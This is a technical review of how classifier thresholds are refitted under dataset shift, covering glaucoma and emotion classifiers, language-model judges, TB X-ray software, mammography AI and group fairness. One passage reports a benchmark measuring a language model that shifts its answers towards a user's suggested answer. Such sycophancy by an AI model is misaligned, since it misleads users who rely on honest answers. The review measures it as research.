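Balanced accuracy within the training datasets was about 0.85, so refitting recovered only a tenth of the loss. The 95% confidence interval for the gain, based on three seeds, runs from −0.014 to 0.061. Balanced accuracy rose for 23 of the 30 combinations of network, source and target, and fell for seven.

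Rahman and colleagues do not report an oracle threshold, but AUROC gives a rough idea of it. If the scores in the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the highest possible balanced accuracy is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.702 this comes to about 0.65. The refitted thresholds were therefore already close to the best that any threshold could do. More labels confirm this: with 30% of the target images instead of 10%, balanced accuracy was 0.645.

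Better ranking would raise the best balanced accuracy that a new threshold could reach. Adjusting the colours of every image to match the average of the training images raised AUROC on the other datasets to 0.755, without using any target labels. By the same formula, the best balanced accuracy rises to about 0.69. Training on two datasets at once did not help, with an AUROC of 0.695.

Refitting mainly exchanged false alarms for missed cases. The networks missed 39% of glaucoma cases after refitting, up from 27%. At a prevalence of 40%, roughly that of the three datasets combined, the new threshold avoids about two false alarms for each additional missed case. Many screening programmes would reject that exchange, even though balanced accuracy improved.

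The old threshold was clearly misplaced for one combination of source and target. Networks trained on ACRIMA, a Spanish dataset, flagged most of the images in another dataset, RIM-ONE DL, with a sensitivity of 0.917 and a specificity of 0.187. Refitting changed these to 0.606 and 0.602. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.052, though this was the largest gain for any source and target.

Refitting did make the networks more consistent. For one network design, EfficientNet-B0, the standard deviation of specificity between seeds fell from 0.170 to 0.008. Thirteen of the 15 networks trained on ACRIMA had separated the classes perfectly on their source validation images, so a wide range of thresholds worked equally well on those images and the choice among them was arbitrary. Across all 45 networks, the thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.95.

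The results of the same procedure varied with the emotion classifiers. The next table shows mean F1 for five of the six directions and the number of target texts that Öhman and Koufakou used to choose the new thresholds.

| Trained on | Tested on | Texts for the new thresholds | F1, old thresholds | F1, new thresholds | F1, classifier trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XED | BRIGHTER | 115 | 0.023 | 0.562 | 0.702 |
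| GoEmotions | BRIGHTER | 115 | 0.253 | 0.582 | 0.702 |
| GoEmotions | XED | 2,810 | 0.210 | 0.363 | 0.555 |
| BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | 5,426 | 0.115 | 0.243 | 0.569 |
| XED | GoEmotions | 5,426 | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.569 |

The two directions with the fewest labels had the largest gains, and one of the two with the most labels had no gain. The XED classifier had enough labels on GoEmotions, but its AUROC there was 0.710, compared with 0.950 for the classifier trained on GoEmotions.

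A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee a high F1. The BRIGHTER classifier had an AUROC of 0.855 on GoEmotions, the highest of the six directions, but its F1 with new thresholds was only 0.243, partly because several of the emotions are rare in GoEmotions.

Surprise was the emotion with the worst ranking. Öhman and Koufakou also trained a single network with a separate output for each collection, to compare scores for the same texts. On BRIGHTER texts, the XED and BRIGHTER outputs for surprise had a rank correlation of only 0.33. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" was near the 77th percentile by the XED output but the 5th by the BRIGHTER one. Of the 103 texts in the top quarter by the BRIGHTER output and the bottom quarter by the XED output, 66 were labelled as surprise, compared with only one of the 28 texts with the opposite pattern. Because the second group has higher XED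 scores, any threshold on the XED output low enough to flag the first group also flags the second.

For fear, by contrast, the two outputs differed mostly in scale. On BRIGHTER texts, the BRIGHTER output flagged 71% as fearful and the GoEmotions output flagged 8%, but their rank correlation was 0.90.

Comparing two classifiers this way does not replace target labels. In 23 of the 30 combinations of emotion, source and target, the two classifiers' outputs had a rank correlation of at least 0.70. Yet in 15 of those 23, the transferred classifier was at most half as good at separating positives from negatives as one trained on the target.

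Cao and colleagues had a similar problem with their classifier for biomedical names when they trained it on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Mean AUROC was 0.851, compared with 0.910 on new documents from familiar datasets. A threshold aimed at 95% precision achieved 91.0%, but the greater loss was in the share of correct names accepted, which fell from 59% to 17%. A stricter threshold could restore the precision, but it would accept even fewer names. Cao and colleagues warn that 25 to 100 labelled documents from the new dataset may not be enough to restore the share of correct names accepted.

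Two classifiers can also have nearly the same AUROC and still perform differently at their best thresholds, because AUROC averages over the whole ROC curve. Guo and colleagues compared Jev with an automatic scorer at judging whether GPT-3.5's replies help with harmful requests. AUROC was 0.928 for Jev and 0.938 for the scorer. Agreement with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was 0.668 for Jev and 0.790 for the scorer. The best possible threshold raised Jev's kappa only to 0.688.

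### Which correction recovered the most?

Öhman and Koufakou also compared how much error the corrections described earlier left in the probabilities. They applied the same correction to each transferred classifier and to a classifier trained on the target, then subtracted the target-trained classifier's Brier score from the transferred classifier's. This difference, the excess Brier score, is zero if the transferred classifier is as good as the target-trained one.

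| Correction | Needs from the target | Mean excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.112 |
| Correction for prevalence | The prevalence | 0.055 |
| EM method | Unlabelled texts | 0.122 |
| Intercept shift | Labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | Labelled texts | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | Labelled texts | 0.023 |

Knowing only each emotion's frequency removed half of the excess error, and fitting an intercept on labels removed 72%. Adding a slope made little difference on average. These figures are for the full calibration sets, which ranged from 115 to 5,426 texts.

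In one case, which the averages obscure, shifting the scores was not enough. When the classifier for fear was moved from XED to BRIGHTER, its excess Brier score was 0.404 before recalibration. An intercept shift reduced it to 0.094, Platt scaling to 0.098, and isotonic regression to 0.039. This suggests that the relation between old scores and true frequencies was curved in a way that the first two methods could not fully correct. Isotonic regression achieved this with only 115 texts, although its results varied more between training runs.

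A small excess Brier score does not guarantee good decisions. When the BRIGHTER classifier moved to GoEmotions, an intercept shift cut the excess from 0.172 to 0.008, but F1 for the same transfer reached only 0.243, against 0.569 for the classifier trained on GoEmotions. When an emotion is rare, giving every text a low probability produces a low Brier score, so failing to pick out the few positives adds little to the score.

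The EM method, which needs no labels, worsened the results in both experiments that used it. In the emotion experiment, the mean excess rose from 0.112 to 0.122, or to 0.125 when Öhman and Koufakou first calibrated the classifiers on their source data. For Jev, median F1 fell from 0.706 to 0.690 or 0.571, depending on the source prevalence that Guo and colleagues assumed. Correcting directly for prevalence worked for the emotions, so prevalence did matter there, but the scores had also changed in other ways, which violates EM's assumption of a pure prior shift.

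In the video tests, the choice of objective mattered as much as the choice of method. Refitting the threshold to maximize Youden's J was less accurate than an intercept shift in all four tests in the table, and less accurate than the old threshold on NExT-GQA. The threshold that maximizes J equals the prevalence, which is only 13% on OVO-Bench, so the system labels many clips as ready that probably are not.

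### How many labels made a difference?

For Jev, going from 10 to 20 labels raised median F1 by 0.004. For the glaucoma networks, going from 5% of the target images to 30% raised balanced accuracy from 0.634 to 0.645. In both experiments, most of the benefit came from the smallest sample tested, which is consistent with the earlier calculations.

Öhman and Koufakou repeated their intercept and Platt corrections with random samples of 25, 50 and 100 texts. The results depended on the target:

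- On XED, about 50 texts did nearly as well as the full set of 2,810.
- On GoEmotions, random samples had to be larger, because small ones often contained no positives for the rarer emotions. When Öhman and Koufakou made sure that both classes were present, 25 texts were nearly as good as the full set of 5,426.
- On BRIGHTER, the remaining error hardly changed with the number of texts. The full set has only 115, so the experiment cannot show what several hundred would have done.

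When a random sample contained only one class, Öhman and Koufakou left the scores uncorrected, so the average for small samples includes both successful corrections and uncorrected scores.

A small sample is also weak evidence about whether the ranking is intact. If a classifier ranks cases no better than chance, the AUROC measured on a sample has a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀))

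for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. With five of each, this is 0.19, so a useless classifier could easily appear to have an AUROC of 0.7. With 30 positives and 72 negatives it is 0.06, which is enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.5. Ten labels may therefore be enough to move a threshold but not to show whether moving it is worthwhile.

### Faulty labels

Refitting makes a classifier's decisions agree with the calibration labels, so it helps only if those labels record what the user cares about. For example, on the three Jev benchmarks with faulty labels, median AUROC was 0.540, close to chance. Ten labels still raised median F1 from 0.640 to 0.827, but flagging everything would have given 0.826.

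One of the three is the sycophancy benchmark, in which a language model answers questions after the user suggests an answer. Guo and colleagues found that its labels actually record whether the answer was wrong. The model got most of the questions wrong even when the user gave no opinion, so 123 of the 150 answers counted as sycophantic. They corrected the labels to count only answers that moved towards the user's suggestion, which left 15 positives. A threshold fitted on the original labels would flag nearly all 150 answers and have an F1 of 0.90 on those labels. Flagging every answer has an F1 of 0.18 on the corrected labels.

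Labels from a language model can depend heavily on which model assigns them. On a benchmark that tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, two judge models given the same instructions had an agreement (kappa) of only 0.05. A threshold that suits one judge's labels may be useless for the other's.

The glaucoma study includes a fourth dataset, G1020, on which no network did better than chance. Refitting on 102 of its images changed mean balanced accuracy from 0.498 to 0.496. Doctors look for an enlarged "cup", the hollow at the centre of the optic disc, as a sign of glaucoma, but Rahman and colleagues found that the cup's relative height separated the two classes in G1020 with an AUROC of only 0.526. Even networks trained on G1020 had a mean AUROC of 0.523 on other G1020 images. Either the labels are unreliable or the photographs do not show what the labels record, so more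 calibration images from G1020 would not help.

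## How do screening programmes set thresholds locally?

Screening programmes for tuberculosis and breast cancer have set local thresholds for years. The most thorough method needs confirmed results from hundreds or thousands of people, far more than the 10 to 100 labels used in many of the experiments described earlier. Programmes that can't collect that many start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as results come in. They often base the threshold on the share of people the software flags, which they can measure without any labels.

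### Why the same X-ray score can mean different things

Software for tuberculosis (TB) screening scores each chest X-ray from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. People who score above the threshold give a sputum sample, which a laboratory checks for TB bacteria, usually with Xpert, a rapid molecular test. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted such software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. WHO advises each programme to calibrate the threshold locally, then to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and sputum tests.

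The scores are not probabilities, and each manufacturer uses its own scale. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans. At a threshold of 0.5, some products detected fewer than half of the TB cases and one detected 89%, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026).

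The scale can also change between versions of one product. Stop TB Partnership's training module *Introduction to Threshold Selection* gives preliminary figures for CAD4TB, a widely used product. At a threshold of 50, version 6 detected 97% of cases and avoided 30% of the Xpert tests needed to test everyone, while version 7 detected 90% and avoided 52%. To keep detecting 97% of cases, a programme would have had to lower its threshold after the update.

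Even with one version of one product, the same score corresponds to a different chance of TB in different groups. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, analysed a Ugandan programme that screened 52,835 people. The score at which about 2% of people had TB was 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. The programme found TB about four times as often in men as in women, and older people more often had other lung abnormalities that raised their scores. Scars from earlier TB also raise scores. In the South African comparison, a product called qXR had a specificity of 87% at a threshold of 0.5 among people who had never had TB, but only 37% among those who had.

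### People with HIV

TB tends to form fewer cavities in the lungs of people with HIV, which makes it harder to see on an X-ray. *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test* (2022) measured this effect by pooling the X-rays and records of 3,727 people from four studies. All had sought care for symptoms, and 621 had HIV and 645 had confirmed TB. The researchers scored every X-ray with three software products and adjusted for other differences between patients.

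| Product | Threshold | Change in sensitivity with HIV, in percentage points (95% interval) | Change with smear-negative TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB, version 6 | 54 out of 100 | −13.4 (−21.1 to −6.9) | −12.3 |
| Lunit, version 3.1 | 17 out of 100 | +2.2 (−3.6 to +6.3) | −17.2 |
| qXR, version 2 | 0.44 out of 1 | −13.4 (−21.5 to −6.6) | −16.6 |

TB is smear-negative when a microscope shows no bacteria in the sputum. The researchers recommend separate thresholds by HIV and smear status. A programme can ask about HIV before it applies a threshold, but it usually learns smear status only from a sputum sample, and the threshold is meant to decide who gives one.

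A lower threshold for people with HIV would find more of their TB but further reduce specificity, which is already lower than in people without HIV. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues describe, sensitivity was 90% and specificity 72% in people without HIV, compared with 82% and 65% in people with HIV. Since both were lower at the same threshold, the software was also worse at ranking people with TB above those without it among people with HIV.

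The effect varies by setting. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study of 9,914 people in rural South Africa, found that HIV status made no difference to the accuracy of an older version of CAD4TB, though only 99 people had TB. But *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that at a clinic for advanced HIV in Mozambique, the national threshold of 0.5 flagged only 58 of 116 patients diagnosed with TB. Laboratory tests had confirmed just 24 of those diagnoses, so the true sensitivity is uncertain. Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a sputum test that a patient with HIV would otherwise get.

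### What a full calibration study costs

The standard protocol is WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. It dates from 2021, and WHO developed it with TDR, a research programme on tropical diseases. The toolkit offers two designs:

- In a cross-sectional study, everyone who comes for screening has an X-ray and gives one or two sputum samples, whatever their score or symptoms.
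- In a case-control study, researchers collect X-rays from people already known to have TB and from people known not to have it.

An online tool then calculates sensitivity, specificity, missed cases and testing costs at every possible threshold, and the programme chooses among them.

The toolkit asks for enough TB cases to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. For an expected sensitivity Se, the usual formula for a 95% interval gives

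TB cases needed = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / 0.05²

This comes to 138 cases at a sensitivity of 90% and 323 at 70%. Even 138 is more than twice the minimum of 59 positives required for a formal guarantee of 95% sensitivity. In a cross-sectional study, the total also depends on how common TB is. The last column below uses the toolkit's assumed price of $13 per Xpert test and leaves out the costs of staff, transport and X-rays.

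| Design and TB prevalence | People needed, sensitivity 90% | People needed, sensitivity 70% | Cost of tests, sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional, 0.5% | 27,600 | 64,600 | $359,000 |
| Cross-sectional, 2% | 6,900 | 16,150 | $90,000 |
| Cross-sectional, 5% | 2,760 | 6,460 | $36,000 |
| Cross-sectional, 20% | 690 | 1,615 | $9,000 |
| Case-control | 276 | 646 | $3,600 or less |

At 2% prevalence, two sites that each run ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need about 17 months to test 6,900 people. A random sample of 50 people, a typical size in the research experiments, would contain one TB case on average and none 36% of the time.

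A case-control study is much cheaper because it can reuse old records, but it can give the wrong threshold. Patients at a TB clinic are usually sicker than those a mobile van finds in the community, so their X-rays tend to score higher. A threshold that catches 90% of clinic patients may catch a much smaller share in the community. The toolkit therefore rules out clinic data for calibrating community screening and suggests cases from a recent prevalence survey instead.

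Each group that needs its own threshold also needs its own full sample. In the toolkit's example, setting separate thresholds for people with and without HIV requires 323 people with TB and 323 without it in each group, or 1,292 in all.

### Simpler strategies

For programmes without the money or statisticians for a full study, the Stop TB Partnership describes three alternatives.

| Strategy | How the programme sets the threshold | Sputum results it uses |
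|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Adopts one from the manufacturer, a publication or earlier experience, and keeps it | None |
| Reactive adjustment | Moves it in small steps when something goes wrong, such as too many missed cases | Those from routine screening |
| Iterative calibration | Chooses a target, such as the share of people to test, and re-estimates the threshold in rounds until it meets the target | Everyone's, or only those of people above the threshold |
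| Full calibration study | Follows the WHO toolkit | Everyone's |

The "set and forget" strategy works only if the software performs the same in the new population as in the one the threshold came from, which is unlikely according to the training module. Iterative calibration, which the partnership developed with Google, can run alongside normal screening but requires considerable statistical skill. With all of these strategies, the programme has to ask the manufacturer to change the threshold in the software.

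Buyers who order CAD4TB through the partnership's supply service can get a small calibration study from the manufacturer, Delft Imaging. It uses at most 200 local X-rays, 100 with TB and 100 normal. With 100 TB cases, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, close to the toolkit's standard. The normal X-rays may be a weaker point, because if they leave out people with scars or other lung diseases, the software will raise more false alarms in practice than in the study. The offer covers only one study, so a programme that moves to a new population needs another method.

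### Manila: from 25 to 28 to 32

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Médecins Sans Frontières programme used a simple form of iterative adjustment. The programme screened people aged 15 and over in Tondo, a poor, crowded district of Manila, using an X-ray machine in a truck and version 7 of CAD4TB.

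Before the software arrived, radiologists on site had examined 641 people and sent 224 of them (35%) for an Xpert test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and ranked the scores. The 224th highest was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have referred as many people as the radiologists did, though not necessarily the same people. The team didn't need TB results to calculate this. They started with a slightly lower threshold, 25, to miss fewer cases.

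The laboratory could test 30 people a day from a site that screened up to 87, so the software could refer at most about 35% of the people screened. Longer waits for results would have been a serious problem, because many people in Tondo move often and staff might not have found them again.

After two weeks, the software had referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%. At a threshold of 28 it would have referred 29, so the team raised the threshold to 28. The sample was small, and the true referral rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 28% to 48%. But the new threshold worked well, with a referral rate of 32.6% over nearly eight months.

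By then the programme had enough sputum results to see the drawbacks of each threshold. The next table shows what would have happened to the people who scored 28 or more.

| Threshold | Xpert tests | TB cases found | Cases missed compared with 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 would save 402 tests and miss seven cases, or 57 tests saved per missed case. The team accepted this trade-off and adopted 32 in July 2023. Raising the threshold further to 60, the manufacturer's recommendation, would have saved only about 15 tests for each additional missed case. It would have missed 26% of the cases found at 28, which the team considered unacceptable.

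| Threshold in use | People screened | Referred because of their score | Xpert tests positive | TB cases per 100 people screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| 32 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2 |

The programme found 633 people with TB in a year. The number of cases per 100 people fell by 14% after the last change, but the new threshold probably explains little of that, because the earlier data suggest it should miss only about 2% of cases. The people screened later may have had less TB, and some of the difference could be chance.

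Interviews with staff showed another benefit of adjusting the threshold openly. Staff lost confidence in the software when it disagreed with a radiologist about a particular patient, but regained some when they saw the results and knew the threshold could change.

The first two thresholds took almost no resources to set, and the third relied on tests the programme was already doing. A full WHO study would still have been feasible. At 5% prevalence it takes 2,760 tests, not many more than the 2,218 used for the last decision, and it would have included people with low scores.

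### Missed cases that nobody tests for

A programme that tests only people above the threshold can count its false alarms but not its missed cases. In Manila, people below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% to 97%, but this covers only people who were tested. Only 53 people with scores from 24 to 27 were tested, and one had TB. That rate, 1.9%, is no lower than the 1.5% among people with scores from 28 to 31, so the data don't show that people below the threshold have a lower risk.

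The Ugandan programme had the same problem on a larger scale. It began with a threshold of 0.5, lowered it to 0.2 after a month and to 0.1 four months later, partly to make use of spare testing capacity. Even so, 43,886 people scored below 0.1, and the programme did not ask them for sputum. Sung and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of them had TB:

| Assumed TB prevalence below a score of 0.1 | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Sensitivity at 0.1 |
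|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| 0.3% | 0.83 | 65.6% | 74.5% |

The first assumption implies about 44 hidden cases and the second about 130, compared with the 382 that the programme found. Sung and colleagues prefer the first because it agrees with data from another Ugandan study, which tested everyone. Specificity hardly depends on the assumption, since nearly all people with low scores are healthy either way.

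Chen and colleagues recommend testing a random sample of people below the threshold and weighting the results. If the Ugandan programme had tested one in ten of these people, each case found would count as ten. This would have taken nearly 4,400 tests, costing $57,000 at the toolkit's price, and found about four cases if the prevalence was 0.1%. The estimated number of missed cases would then range from about 11 to 100, which is imprecise but enough to cast doubt on the higher assumption.

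Sputum tests miss cases too. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of people who lived with TB patients, in which a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of 23 cases. More samples and later follow-up found the rest. If the missed cases tend to be early ones with faint signs on the X-ray, a threshold based on a single test will look more sensitive than it is.

### One threshold for each mammography machine

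Breast screening has even fewer positives than TB screening, often fewer than ten cancers per 1,000 women. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* used 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme with three types of machine. A commercial product, ProFound AI, scored each mammogram from 0 to 100. The data included 130 cancers, 15 of which were found within a year after radiologists had judged the mammogram normal.

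The researchers chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J, first for all machines together (23) and then for each one.

| Machine | Cancers | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| Philips | 35 | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |
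| GE | 21 | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| All | 130 | 7 | 18.6% | 83.8% | – | 12.7% | 85.4% |

With separate thresholds, the software raised many fewer false alarms on the Siemens and GE machines. It caught four more cancers on the Philips machine but two fewer on the Siemens. It was still not good enough for the Philips machine, where radiologists had detected 94% of cancers without it. The researchers suspect that the software was trained on too few images from this machine, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using it there.

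These thresholds are uncertain because the researchers had too few cancers to test them on separate data, and the GE threshold is based on only 21. The gains are therefore probably somewhat overstated. With cancer in only 0.6% of mammograms, maximising Youden's J treats one missed cancer as equal to about 170 false alarms. This helps explain why the software still flagged twice as many women as the radiologists sent for a joint review.

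### AIMS: 10,000 cases per centre

The UK study AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening) set thresholds with far more data. Two people normally read each mammogram in the UK, and disagreements go to a further review called arbitration. AIMS tested whether Google's software could replace the second reader. Google used 10,000 cases from each of two London centres to choose that centre's threshold, and the researchers then excluded those women from the test (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

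The test covered 45,602 other women, and 22 readers carried out the arbitration afresh.

| Result after arbitration | Two human readers | One reader and the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Sensitivity is low in both columns because the study also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have seen. Total reading time fell by an estimated 40%, despite the extra arbitrations.

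The effect on workload differed between the centres even though the software was about equally accurate at both. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, but by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. The best threshold therefore depends on a centre's procedures as well as its patients and machines.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the software live at the same two services in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it influence care. They had set the initial thresholds on historical data, mostly from 2016. AUROC was still 0.98, but the software flagged far too many women.

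| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled by the software, initial threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Recalled by the first human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Recalled by the software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Recalled by the first human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The thresholds were precise because they were based on thousands of labelled cases, but those cases reflected conditions that no longer applied. Part of the change probably came from new machines. In the historical data, the software had already recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer model from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% on the older one.

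### Delayed results, drift and software updates

Kelly and colleagues set thresholds using the recall rate, because the true outcomes take up to 39 months and only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer that screening detected. After about two weeks, they chose new thresholds intended to keep the software's recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the first human reader's. Service 1 met this target but service 2 did not. Recall rates varied a lot from week to week, which makes it hard to set a threshold from two weeks of data.

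Referral and recall rates are quick and cheap to monitor, but they can't show why the software is flagging more people. Raising the threshold is the right response if the software's scores have drifted upwards, but it will miss some cases if more people are ill. Comparing the software with human readers of the same images helps distinguish between these causes, since a rise in disease should increase both recall rates. In the AIMS deployment, human readers recalled no more than about 5% of women, so the software's rate of 11% to 12% pointed to a problem with its scores or threshold.

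Software updates can suddenly change the scores. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of Lunit in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 46% to 23%, increasing false alarms by roughly 40%. The new version was not significantly more specific than the old one when its threshold was reset to restore 90% sensitivity.

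Chen and colleagues advise programmes to stay on a fixed version until they have run the new one alongside it without acting on its scores, to recalibrate before switching, and to keep a way to revert if something goes wrong. Stored X-rays make this easier because a programme can rescore them with the new version, as the Manila team did with its first 641. But a programme that took sputum only from people the old version flagged won't know how many cases the new version would find among the rest.

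## Should a threshold be locked or refitted for each site or group?

A good evaluation of a classifier at new sites tests both a locked and a refitted threshold. This shows how well the finished system works without local adjustment, and how well it works once the site has labelled some cases and moved the threshold. Separate thresholds for groups of people also raise the question of whether two people with the same score should be treated differently.

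### The case for locking

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a strict locked test in *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*. Their model predicts which patients with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will have stable blood pressure 6 to 24 hours after starting drugs to raise it. They chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J using only training patients from one US hospital, and applied the model and threshold unchanged to 453 patients from other hospitals. AUROC was 0.73, about the same as at the first hospital. Sensitivity was 47% and specificity was 80%. They recalibrated the scores only afterwards, reported those results separately and did not count them as independent validation.

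Testing with a locked threshold evaluates the system that a buyer would receive. A locked threshold also needs no local labels and cannot be tuned on the test cases. Supporters add that using one threshold keeps sites comparable, but this argument is weaker because the same score can mean different things at different sites, or even on different mammography machines.

Results at a locked threshold are sometimes enough to show that the threshold is not the main problem. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two commercial lung-nodule detectors on 102 routine CT scans. The detectors found 80% to 89% of the nodules, compared with 90% to 94% for radiologists, and raised more false alarms per scan (5.3 to 8.0, compared with 1.6 to 3.6). Changing the threshold could have improved one of these figures only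 by making the other worse.

### The case for refitting

Some products are meant to have their thresholds adjusted. WHO tells tuberculosis programmes to set thresholds locally, so testing tuberculosis software with a locked threshold measures a use that WHO advises against. A locked test can also lead a buyer to reject a classifier whose main fault is easy to fix. For example, one emotion classifier had an F1 of almost zero on social media posts until it was given new thresholds.

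The usual objections to refitting are that it requires labels and that a threshold fitted on few labels can be worse than the old one. Refitting also gives researchers more choices to exploit, such as the number of labels, how they draw the sample and which measure they maximise. They can avoid this last problem by locking the procedure instead of the threshold. For example, they can commit in advance to drawing 50 random cases, maximising F1 on them and testing on the rest. The result is then about as hard to manipulate as that of a test with a locked threshold.

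A hospital that can't label any cases should rely on the locked result, and one that plans to label 50 should rely on the result for 50. Having both results also helps to explain a failure. In the septic shock study, the locked threshold had a balanced accuracy of 0.63. By the rough formula applied earlier to the glaucoma networks, an AUROC of 0.73 allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 0.67. Refitting the threshold could therefore have added only about 0.04, and the main limit was how well the model ranked patients.

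### How a fixed cutoff created a false finding

Researchers who lock a threshold still have to choose its value. A threshold of 0.5 and a threshold chosen on source data can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is better.

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models to estimate how strongly each input, such as blood sugar, should affect a prediction. They then fitted logistic regressions that pulled the coefficients towards these estimates, and compared them with an ordinary regularised logistic regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero. In one test, they trained both kinds of model on women aged 29 or younger and tested them on older women. The share who developed diabetes was 0.212 in the training data and 0.495 in the test data.

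At a threshold of 0.5, the language model's estimates appeared to raise F1 by 0.089, with a 95% interval from 0.039 to 0.143. Langseth and colleagues then chose a threshold for every model, including the baseline, by cross-validation on the younger women. The chosen threshold was 0.25 in every case, and the gain disappeared.

| Decision rule for the older women | F1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline, threshold 0.5 | 0.56 |
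| With the language model's estimates, threshold 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Flag everyone | 0.66 |
| Baseline, threshold 0.25 | 0.72 |

Moving the baseline's threshold raised F1 by 0.166, nearly twice the apparent gain from the language model. At a threshold of 0.5, neither model did better than flagging everyone.

The false gain arose because 0.5 was far too high a threshold for the older women. If prevalence were the only thing that had changed, a score of 0.5 would have corresponded to a true probability of about 0.78. The language model's estimates made the predicted probabilities more extreme, so more women scored above 0.5. This raised F1 whether or not the model ranked the women better. The same thing happened in a test on heart disease, where prevalence rose from 0.459 to 0.530. Across the two datasets, all eight F1 gains were statistically significant with the 0.5 threshold, but none were significant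 with the new thresholds.

The language model's estimates did have one benefit that doesn't depend on a threshold. They reduced log loss by about 12% on the heart disease data (95% interval 4% to 20%) and by about 3% on the diabetes data, where the interval included zero.

The correction used no labels from the older women, which supports locking a threshold chosen on source data over locking 0.5. But its success depended on the direction of the shift. The threshold that maximised F1 for the younger women was low, and the rise in prevalence meant an even lower one was needed. If prevalence had fallen instead, 0.25 might have been too low.

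### Groups with different prevalence

A hospital that sets its own threshold can apply it to every patient. Separate thresholds for men and women, or for Black and White people, treat people within the same institution differently, which can be unlawful. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain that US courts give extra scrutiny to government decisions based explicitly on race or gender. A single threshold can also be unlawful in areas such as employment and housing if it harms one group more than another without good reason.

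The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a classifier scores everyone either 0.7 or 0.2, the scores are calibrated in both groups, and the threshold is 0.5.

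| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
| People who score 0.7 (flagged) | 600, of whom 420 are positive | 200, of whom 140 are positive |
| People who score 0.2 (not flagged) | 400, of whom 80 are positive | 800, of whom 160 are positive |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 180/500 = 36% | 60/700 = 9% |
| Share of positives missed | 80/500 = 16% | 160/300 = 53% |

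A score means the same thing in both groups, but a negative person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with a formula, where p is the prevalence:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

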